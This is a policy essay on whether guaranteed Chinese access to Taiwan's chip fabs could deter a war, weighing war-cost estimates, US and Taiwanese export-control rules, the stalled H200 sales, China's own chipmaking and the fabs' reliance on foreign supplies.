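Taiwan's fabs could be used to monitor Chinese companies or to deny them chips. A foundry sees its customers' designs and knows how many chips they order, and Washington has already used export controls to shut Chinese companies out. Chinese companies could buy chips for as long as shared access lasted, but the United States would still be able to cut them off. Selling China more chips could even increase its exposure, because Chinese companies might come to depend more on a supply that the United States could withdraw.

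In Copeland's terms, dependence keeps the peace only while Beijing expects the trade to continue. Farrell and Newman show why it might not. Their theory doesn't justify keeping the controls, though, because the countries targeted also respond. "The Weaponized World Economy," their 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a world in which other powers have chokepoints of their own. China's control of rare earths gives it some means of punishing the United States without attacking Taiwan if Washington breaks a promise about chips.

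### What a war would cost

Estimates of C are very large. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. China's output would fall by 11%, America's by 6.6%, South Korea's by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%. Bloomberg assumes a 40% loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

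Bloomberg's estimate depends heavily on its other assumptions. In its scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other, and a financial panic follows, about as severe as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The war lasts a year for the sake of comparison, although Bloomberg thinks a few months is plausible. The scenario excludes a wider war, which would be far worse: the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither power strikes the other's homeland, and no one uses nuclear weapons.

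Bloomberg assumes that output falls in proportion to chip supply, because a factory missing one critical component can't finish its product. Outside China, production of advanced electronics drops by 75% and production in other chip-using industries by 65%. China keeps its own older chips at home, which limits its shortfall to 30%. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but the chip losses could be larger than Bloomberg estimates, because it uses 2024 data in which Taiwan has 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity, well below the usual figure of about 90%.

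Estimates for a blockade are lower. An earlier Bloomberg study, from January 2024, estimated that a year-long blockade would reduce output by 8.9% in China, 3.3% in the United States and 5% worldwide, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk before counting sanctions or knock-on effects. That figure measures business that a blockade could disrupt, so it isn't comparable with Bloomberg's estimates of lost output.

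Estimates of China's loss from a war vary considerably. USIP's *Costly Conflict* gives Bloomberg's 2024 figure as 16.7% of output, compared with 11% in the 2026 version. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* calls such estimates inherently speculative and quotes Rhodium's admission that crucial data on chip supply chains are not public. The studies agree that war would be ruinous, but they don't establish how large China's loss would be.

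Chips seem to account for less of the deterrent than supporters of shared access might hope, because China would lose a great deal in a war whether or not it could buy Nvidia's latest chips. For each industry, Bloomberg estimates the damage from lost trade and from missing chips, and counts only the larger. A Chinese factory that had already lost its foreign customers would therefore add little to the total by losing its processors. CSIS's *Scared Strait* makes a related point, that "the conflict is the sanction". It predicts that markets would panic as soon as war looked imminent, whether or not governments imposed penalties, but that serious damage to the wider economy would require a blockade, combat or something similar.

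However, *The paradox of wartime commerce* (Grinberg, 2026) challenges the assumption that enemies stop trading once they fight. If some trade continued, China could suffer smaller economic losses from a war than Bloomberg's scenario of a complete break with the United States implies. Continued trade is less likely to save the chip supply, because the fabs would be on the battlefield, and Bloomberg expects fighting or cyberattacks to cut their power and water even if no missile hit them.

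### Threatening to destroy the fabs

In *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris (2021) argue that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so the threat to defeat an invasion is becoming a weaker deterrent. They would rely more on the threat of punishment, by making the loss of the fabs certain if China invaded.

McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades, perhaps through a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers and lead a ban on chip exports to China. Taiwan would also plan missile strikes on fabs in mainland China. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany during the Second World War.

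They pair the threats with reassurance. Beijing's "cost of restraint", meaning what it loses by leaving things as they are, rises if Taiwan seems to be moving away for good. They therefore want Washington to state plainly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, and to stop trying to change the status quo gradually. They hope the threats will make Taiwan "unwantable" by force and the reassurance will make peace tolerable for Beijing.

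Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that the loss of the chip industry would be minor compared with the damage any war would do to China. Roger Cliff, a specialist on China's armed forces, agrees in the US Army War College podcast *Broken Nest* (Cliff, 2022). He notes that China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, which he puts at nearly 5% of its economy, and that a war would probably end that trade. He still thinks any additional harm to China would help as a deterrent, but he would not rely on punishment. Cliff also disputes the premise that China could already conquer the island, and he wants the United States to keep the ability to stop an invasion.

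Other critics doubt that Taiwan would or should carry out the threat. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect China to see the threat as weak, because carrying it out would wreck the centre of Taiwan's own economy. If the United States suggested the idea, Taiwan might also conclude that American help was not coming. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. But once an embargo is imposed in peacetime, it can no longer be held back as a threat to deter an invasion.

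American export controls have made the threat to destroy the fabs a weaker deterrent than it was in 2021, when McKinney and Harris could describe TSMC as China's most important chip supplier. If Beijing's aim is to stop American AI, destroying the fabs would serve that aim. In the worked example under export controls, China loses only 5 in access and gains 30 by denying chips to its rival. The threat would make more sense if China were a major customer, but even then it would mainly discourage a government that hoped to capture the fabs intact.

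### If Taiwan matters more than chips

Many of the critics think sovereignty will determine whether China goes to war, whatever happens to the chips. Roy recalls in Asia Times that many observers in the early 1980s expected China to leave Hong Kong under British administration because it made money for China. Beijing took it back in 1997 anyway and began dismantling its civil liberties in 2020. In 1989 the government also accepted sanctions and damage to its reputation to crush the protests in and around Tiananmen Square. Roy concludes that China won't start a war over technology, but would start one if its leader thought Taiwan was leaving for good and saw no other way to keep power.

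Cliff more broadly criticizes models like the one above for treating China as one rational person, although governments are groups and often choose what is bad for the country. The party's legitimacy rests partly on recovering lost territory. Since people, goods and money already cross the strait fairly freely, Cliff thinks formal unification has almost entirely symbolic value, so no outsider can calculate how much Beijing would sacrifice for it. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a study with the German Marshall Fund, likewise warns that Xi might decide inaction would hurt him more than a risky war.

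These are strong reasons to doubt that shared access could prevent every war, especially one that began with a Taiwanese move towards independence, which Bloomberg also considers the most likely trigger. But if Beijing cares little about chips, it isn't likely to attack because of them. If the objection is right, D and A are both smaller, so shared access is less useful but no more dangerous. Hong Kong and Tiananmen are also imperfect guides, because neither involved a war with the United States.

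McKinney and Harris reply that Beijing has other goals, including "socialist modernization" by 2035, and has tolerated Taiwan's unresolved status for decades. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that China could wait a hundred years for the island. Xi is less patient, but a leader willing to go to war whatever the consequences would presumably not have waited this long.

### Stronger before it is dependent

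The objection that shared access could strengthen an attacker is harder to answer. China could use the chips immediately, but would come to depend on them only over years. In the meantime, the processors could help its armed forces, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say are already working AI into autonomous weapons and battlefield planning. In the worked example, China would have 25 to lose, but stronger armed forces would lower C. If C fell from 80 to below 45, shared access would have helped make war worthwhile for China.

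If China were planning an attack, it could also stockpile as many chips as possible. Outsiders might mistake the orders for growing dependence on Taiwan when China was preparing to do without it.

Copeland admits that open trade can help a dependent country become a long-term threat. As a compromise, he would sell China chips but not the machines to make them, which would keep China dependent for longer but would not keep the chips from its military. Pham and Scholten would restrict technologies with direct military uses and leave more of the rest open. They say their argument holds only if the danger is spread over many years. Someone who expects an attack within the next two or three years has good reason to prefer controls, because new chips would strengthen China's military before China came to depend on them much.

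The closing-window argument is therefore awkward for supporters of shared access. If the danger is greatest before 2030, dependence may grow too slowly to help. Access would have to work mainly by quickly calming Beijing's fear of the American lead.

### Whether either side would believe the promise

Access affects Beijing's decision only as far as Beijing expects it to last. In the worked example, suppose Beijing thinks the promise of access will be kept with probability p. Its expected stake in the chips becomes 5 + 20p, and the expected gain from denial becomes 30 − 20p. With V at 60, shared access prevents an attack if p is at least 12.5%. This threshold is low because Beijing only slightly favored attacking without shared access. The more Beijing wants Taiwan, the higher p has to be, and with V at 80 it has to be at least 62.5%.

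The American record doesn't inspire much confidence. Pham and Scholten report that the Trump administration lifted limits on chip design software in July 2025 and eased the licensing of the H200 in January 2026, and that around ten Chinese companies have since received clearance to buy it. Like Trump's original H200 announcement, these steps gave China more access but would be easy to reverse. Pham and Scholten recommend controls that expire on a fixed date, with published conditions for removing them. Beijing would then at least know what it had to do to keep getting the chips.

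China's promises raise the same problem, because it could sign an agreement, buy the chips and still attack once it was ready. The United States would then have armed its opponent. If the United States broke its word instead, China would lose a supply it had previously managed without. This difference may explain why Copeland makes continued access depend on China acting moderately.

Access could be conditional without Washington having the power to cut it off. If China attacked, the fabs would probably stop without any American decision, because they need constant power, imported materials and engineers willing to come to work. The United States could therefore make the peacetime supply much harder to revoke and still keep most of the deterrent. But in cases short of war, such as a partial blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island, the fabs might keep running, and someone would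 have to decide whether China still got its chips.

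## Lifting US export controls: which rules, in what order, and whether China would buy

The United States would have to change its export rules to promise China access. It wrote these rules at different times for different goods. The president could lift some of them in a day, but lifting others would require action by Congress or a foreign government. Taiwan also has its own export rules.

### Who can change the rules

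The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch wide power over exports that bear on national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and does not have to consult the public first. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, took effect on 15 January 2026, the day the bureau published it, and the bureau could withdraw it just as quickly.

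Congress may soon take away part of this discretion. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a step Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips end up, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment.

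Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package. The bills were not yet law. If the package passes, the president could still license H200s for China, but could not promise newer chips without going back to Congress.

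### Finished AI chips

The control on finished processors is based on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, processors that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, as have some weaker data-centre chips.

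Until January 2026 the bureau applied a presumption of denial to those licences. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell processor, scores about 36,000, so applications to export it still face a presumption of denial.

The exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale. Total shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of that model. An independent American laboratory must test, on US soil, a sample from each shipment. The buyer can't be a military user and must keep military users from renting the chips remotely. The exporter must list the remote customers in China and several other countries.

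Some of these conditions work against shared access. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States, so a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. An H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States for testing before it goes to China. The exporter must also certify that production for China won't take foundry capacity away from American users of similar or better chips, which gives American customers priority over Chinese ones at TSMC.

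The 50% limit tightens as a chip model ages. If American customers have received a million H200s since the launch, China may receive up to 500,000. Once those customers move to newer processors, the American total stops growing, and so does China's allowance.

Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by putting the chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chips go. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces this requirement to November 2023. The law firm adds that data centres which received chips without a valid licence may keep using them for now.

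A Chinese company could still pay a Malaysian data centre for time on processors it was not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, described as an interim final rule in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify their users, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements.

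Lifting the control on finished chips would help China faster than any other change, because the chips arrive with their memory attached and run the Nvidia software that most AI developers already know. The Commerce Department could lift this control alone, unless Congress passes the Blackwell ban.

### Chinese designs at foreign foundries

US export controls restrict chips according to what they can do and who is buying them, so TSMC is allowed to make some very advanced chips for Chinese companies. Xiaomi, for example, introduced a phone processor in May 2025 that uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, then the most advanced in volume production.

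Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any logic chip of the 16-nanometre generation or newer is a restricted AI processor. An approved designer or packaging company can rebut the presumption, for instance by certifying that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Xiaomi's processor has 19 billion and an H200 has 80 billion, so the rule lets ordinary phone chips through and stops large AI processors.

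The Commerce Department could relax this rule without congressional approval. Companies that design their own AI processors, such as Alibaba and Baidu, could then have them made in Taiwan. They would get faster and more efficient chips than a Chinese foundry can make and could keep using their own software. They would learn little about running an advanced fab, so they would still need TSMC.

### High-bandwidth memory

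The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory covers practically every type in production. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. Memory already mounted beside a processor falls under the rule for that processor instead.

The Commerce Department could lift this control too, but selling separate memory stacks to China would mainly help it build its own processors. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, which suggests it badly wanted to stop relying on foreign supplies. If Washington allowed TSMC to make Chinese AI processors, it could let manufacturers mount the memory in Taiwan and still forbid the sale of separate stacks to China.

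### Chipmaking machines

American companies need a licence to supply equipment to Chinese fabs that make logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, and US rules also limit the help American engineers may give those fabs. Washington could lift these controls, but not the Dutch and Japanese ones. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to sell China an extreme ultraviolet machine, and it requires licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. Japan has controls on its own equipment makers.

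Most shared-access proposals, including Thompson's and Copeland's, would lift the controls on chips but keep them on these machines. A processor needs replacing after some years, whereas a lithography machine can help make new processors for a decade or more.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows the difference between selling China chips and selling it the equipment to make them. A standard wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips. If 40% of them work, a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month produces 480,000 good chips a month, or nearly 5.8 million a year. A government that regretted selling China half a million processors could stop selling them, but if it had equipped this fab instead, the fab would still produce more than that many every five weeks.

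A later ban would still do some damage, because China would still need memory for all those chips, as well as spare parts and servicing for the machines. But Chinese engineers would keep the skills they had gained by running the machines.

### Named companies

Some Chinese companies face restrictions whatever they want to buy. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, and in December 2020 it added SMIC. Since 2020, a special version of the foreign direct product rule has also stopped foreign foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence.

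Entity List restrictions are harder to lift than the rules on goods. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury must agree unanimously to remove a company from the list. For Huawei, a 2019 defence act also requires the commerce secretary to certify to Congress that it has met certain conditions. Washington could therefore open TSMC to Chinese AI designs in general and still exclude Huawei. Huawei has the most to gain from access because it already has competitive designs and large customers, and mainly lacks a good enough foundry.

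Washington has already suspended a blacklist rule in return for a Chinese concession. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. In November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce, while Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. The truce shows that the two governments can trade export rules against each other, though only for a short time. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) listed the truce's deadline among the matters facing the two leaders a year later.

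### Taiwan's own rules

Even if Washington lifted all its export controls, Taiwanese law would still restrict some sales. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to a list of organisations to which Taiwanese companies may not supply strategic high-technology goods without a permit. Until then, Taiwan had relied heavily on American rules to keep its chips from Huawei. The listing is in force, and Taipei can change it on its own.

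Taiwan's National Security Act also makes it a crime to pass listed core technologies to China, including the manufacturing processes for chips of 14 nanometres and below. The Act would stop anyone from offering Beijing these processes as part of a bargain, but it would not stop TSMC from selling finished wafers to a Chinese customer.

Article 5.2 of the trade agreement that Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026 commits Taiwan to work with Washington on export controls. The agreement could take effect only if Taiwan's legislature approved it. Once in force, the commitment would make it harder for Taipei to open sales to China on its own.

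Taiwan's government also set out a plan in 2026 to make unauthorised exports of AI chips a crime. The Foreign Trade Act already allows prison sentences for unlicensed shipments of certain goods to restricted destinations, but many other breaches bring only fines. The plan would not bind exporters until it became law, but Taiwan was moving to tighten its rules while the United States was loosening one of its own. A shared-access arrangement would require both governments to reverse their policies.

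### The H200 as a test

Trump's permission to sell the H200 is the closest thing so far to a trial of easier access. Washington takes its 25% share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The ten approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Beijing then delayed the chips' import. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according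 to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, though with 600,000 chips stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have little reason to send more. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness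 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The sales figure and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. Assuming an H200 costs between $30,000 and $40,000, $2.4 billion pays for 60,000 to 80,000 of them, while the stockpile would be worth around $20 billion. Nvidia may have recorded most of the stockpile's sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the stockpile count, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. The companies known to have H200s in mainland China seem to have tens of thousands in total.

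Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

The reluctance comes from the Chinese government. Its reported instructions make sense if it wants Nvidia's chips only where Chinese chips are weakest. The H200 is hardest to replace for training leading models. Inference is easier to move to other processors, and Beijing is keeping that large, steady market for Chinese chipmakers.

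This is a serious problem for the argument that access would restrain China. In the earlier worked example, shared access raised the value of China's own supply from 5 to 25. Washington can offer access worth that much, but Beijing decides how much to accept, and so far it has accepted very little. If China keeps turning down most of the supply, it won't have much to lose when a war cuts that supply off.

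China's response to the H200 may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a better offer, though. Washington was allowing sales of an ageing chip, with a 25% charge and an American inspection, and could end them whenever it liked. Beijing might respond differently to orders at TSMC, because the designs and software would remain Chinese. It already tolerates large Chinese orders at TSMC for chips that the controls allow, but it might still tell companies to place their AI orders with SMIC.

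### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors and SMIC makes most of its advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading processor, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong is also about 600,000.

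Early figures for Huawei's Ascend processors make Chinese manufacturing look stronger than it was. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C in 2025, it found logic chips from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In March 2025, CSIS estimated that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend logic chips for Huawei through intermediaries. Each 910C uses two of these chips, so that was enough for about a million processors.

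A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H200's computing performance. According to plans Huawei published in September 2025, its next processor, the Ascend 950, performs a quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 8,000 on the American scale, about half the H200's. The Ascend 960, due in late 2027, would double that score, matching the H200 more than three years after Nvidia began shipping it.

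Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend processors and can outperform a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but it uses about four times as much electricity, according to an April 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. China has plenty of electricity, so this works as long as Huawei can get enough chips.

SMIC's main handicap is lithography. Without extreme ultraviolet machines it has to pattern the finest layers several times over, which takes longer and spoils more chips. TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor in December 2025 and found that SMIC had improved on its 7-nanometre process but still fitted less circuitry into the same area than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which had been in production since 2020. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026.

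China's own extreme ultraviolet machine is further off. According to the Reuters report of December 2025, the prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If 2030 is right, the controls on machines will keep much of their value until about the end of the decade.

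### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified and China about 15%, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's total.

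The controls are only one cause of this gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres and Nvidia was well ahead before 2022. But server prices in China are good evidence that the controls have an effect, because companies wouldn't pay three times last year's price for a server if they could buy an equally good Chinese one.

There is much less evidence about how export controls affect military capability. An army can do a great deal with a few thousand processors, while a company training a leading model may want hundreds of thousands, and the controls are better at limiting large quantities than at stopping small ones. They may still slow China's armed forces indirectly by slowing the civilian industry, whose models and skills the forces can use.

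Some banned chips also reach China despite the controls. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each. Chinese buyers can therefore get some of the best American processors, but few can afford them in large numbers.

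Critics argue that the controls have given China a reason to replace American chips sooner. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would once have bought from Nvidia almost automatically, and the revenue from those customers pays for the development of better chips.

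However, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before this. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls probably sped up this effort, and they persuaded private companies to join it. Nobody can measure how much faster it went, because we can't observe what China would have done if it had kept its access.

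Critics may be right that the controls caused China's distrust, but the H200 episode suggests that lifting them now would not quickly remove it. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing went on protecting its own chipmakers.

The evidence for keeping the controls on chipmaking machines is stronger than the evidence for keeping those on chips. SMIC is held back by its lack of these machines, which China has not yet managed to replace despite its money and engineers. The chip controls limit how much computing China has, but as Mallaby pointed out, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones.

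Allowing chip sales to China would still be a large concession. On the American scale, 600,000 H200s total about 9.5 billion points of performance, compared with about 7.2 billion for the same number of 910Cs. Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile would give China more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei plans to make in 2026.

### An order for lifting them

A cautious government would first lift controls on the products it could most easily stop supplying, and lift those on chipmaking machines last, if at all. The order below is one way to do that. Each step would depend on China keeping its commitments, including any limits on military use that the two governments could verify.

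| Step | What Washington would allow | Who would have to act | What it could still withhold later | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H200-class chips, shipped directly from Taiwan in fixed quantities | Commerce Department, and Beijing for imports | Further deliveries | Chips already in China |
| 2 | Newer processors, after a set delay | Commerce Department, and Congress if the Blackwell ban passes | Further deliveries and technical support | Chips already in China and models trained on them |
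| 3 | AI designs from approved civilian companies at TSMC, with memory mounted in Taiwan | Commerce Department, and Taipei for any company it has listed | Unfinished orders | Delivered chips and design experience |
| 4 | Civilian orders from Huawei and other blacklisted companies | Commerce Department for single licences, the committee for full removal, and Taipei | New licences | Huawei's gains in customers and income |
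| 5 | Loose high-bandwidth memory | Commerce Department | Further deliveries | Chinese processors already built with it |
| Last, if at all | Advanced chipmaking machines | Washington, The Hague and Tokyo | New machines, spare parts and servicing | Machines in place and the skills to run them |

Step 1 would need only small changes to the January 2026 rule. The Commerce Department could extend the easier treatment to shipments from Taiwan and accept testing done there. It could also replace the foundry-capacity condition with an agreed quantity for China, and issue licences for two or three years at a time. Beijing would still have to let the chips in. If it refused even on those terms, Washington would have learned, after making only small changes, that the later steps were unlikely to help.

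At step 2, a delay would preserve some of the American lead. If Chinese buyers received each generation of processors 18 months after American buyers, they would have good ones but never the newest. That would reassure Washington more than Beijing, which would still fear falling behind.

Step 3 is the first that would make Chinese AI companies direct customers of Taiwan's fabs. It would also tie them to those fabs more closely than buying finished processors would, because a company that has designed a large chip for TSMC's process can't send the same files to SMIC. It has to redo much of the design and test it again, which can take a year or more.

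Washington could stop deliveries at any step, but it would lose leverage as China accumulated chips. With a quota of 50,000 processors a month, China would have 600,000 after a year and could keep using them for several years after a cut-off. Smaller quotas would limit that risk, but they would also give China less to lose by going to war.

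## Keeping the factories running and dividing their output

A promise to supply chips can be kept only if the fabs keep running and have spare capacity. TSMC depends on supplies from several countries that most of the proposals leave out, and in 2026 its customers already want more chips than it can make.

### What the fabs need from abroad

In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) stress, as Pham and Scholten do, how much TSMC depends on foreign machines, materials and software. The fabs also need imported fuel for their electricity.

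| Input | Main source | If the supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, parts and servicing | Netherlands | The newest production lines would soon fail |
| Other machines, for example for inspection | United States and Japan | Repairs and expansion would stall |
| Wafers, light-sensitive coatings and chemicals | Largely Japan | Production would end when stocks ran out |
| Design software | United States | New designs would stall, but existing ones could continue |
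| High-bandwidth memory | Largely South Korea | The fabs could run, but few AI processors could be finished |
| Gas, coal and oil | Australia, the Middle East, the United States and others | Power cuts would follow as reserves ran down |

TSMC depends on ASML long after buying its machines. An extreme ultraviolet machine costs more than €200 million and quickly stops working without ASML's spare parts, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in May 2024. ASML also keeps teams of engineers beside TSMC's fabs, according to a guest in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*. TSMC needs more of ASML's machines to expand, but ASML doesn't expect to make enough to meet demand through 2028.

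Fuel is the most urgent need in a crisis. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and makes more than 40% of its electricity from gas, but it has usually stored less than two weeks' supply of gas. In January 2026, TSMC's managers called the island's power supply their first concern, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Taiwan's economics ministry is more confident. It rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The ministry has also pointed out that spare generating capacity never fell below 6% in 2025 and was above 10% on 342 days (Chuang, *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*, 2026). But those figures measure generating capacity, and gas-fired power stations can't run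 if the gas doesn't arrive.

The ministry had to bring forward its winter fuel planning in July 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East spread to the Red Sea. Taiwan's government also proposed a supplementary budget of about $19.8 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. The island's reliance on gas is likely to grow. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years* that the ministry plans 25 more gas-fired units, with a combined capacity of 26 gigawatts, largely to supply chipmakers and AI data centres.

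### Who could stop production

The Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying TSMC by refusing export licences, and the Japanese, South Korean and American governments could block their own companies in the same way. So even if the United States, China and Taiwan agreed on every detail of China's share, they could not guarantee that the fabs would deliver it.

Washington partly controls the Dutch and Japanese vetoes. Both governments restricted sales to China under American pressure, and neither has much reason of its own to stop supplying TSMC, which has bought more extreme ultraviolet machines than any other company. If Washington backed a shared-access arrangement, the Dutch and Japanese governments would probably accept it.

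The danger for Beijing would be that an American president who later regretted the deal could keep every promise about export licences but quietly press the Dutch government to withhold spare parts. Beijing would therefore want the supplier states to sign as well, or at least to promise in writing to keep the fabs supplied for as long as China kept to the deal.

China could also stop production, because its navy could turn back the gas tankers. A pledge not to attack the fabs would do little to protect production unless it also covered the tankers.

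### Whether the fabs could run after a seizure

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML could shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines remotely and had reassured Dutch officials of this. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The shutdown reportedly works only on those machines, so it would not stop older production lines that don't use them.

An occupier who got around the shutdown would still need spare parts. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself under joint contracts with ASML, so cooperative staff could probably keep part of a fab running for a while.

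Collins and Erickson doubt that the staff would cooperate. Engineers might refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control or secretly damage equipment, and even slightly less careful work could ruin production. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step spoils one chip in 2,000, about 61% of the chips survive. If tired or unwilling staff let each step spoil one in 1,000, only 37% survive.

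Taiwanese officials and executives have said much the same. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* quotes Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, as saying that without key equipment such as ASML's "there is no way TSMC can continue its production". Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factory inoperable. Both wanted to discourage an invasion, so they had a reason to sound certain. They are probably right that the newest lines would stop, at least after some months. It is much less clear how long the older lines could run on stored parts with help from SMIC's engineers.

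A takeover without an invasion would be harder to stop this way. Collins and Erickson imagine Chinese naval exercises that frighten shipping away until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company. The machines are undamaged and the engineers are still at work, and Collins and Erickson think many foreign governments would not cut off a company whose chips they need.

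John Cheng, a retired Hong Kong businessman, takes the opposite view in the Taipei Times. He argues that no democratic government could let its tools and materials serve China's military, so a captured TSMC "would freeze in place" even if China took Taiwan without firing a shot.

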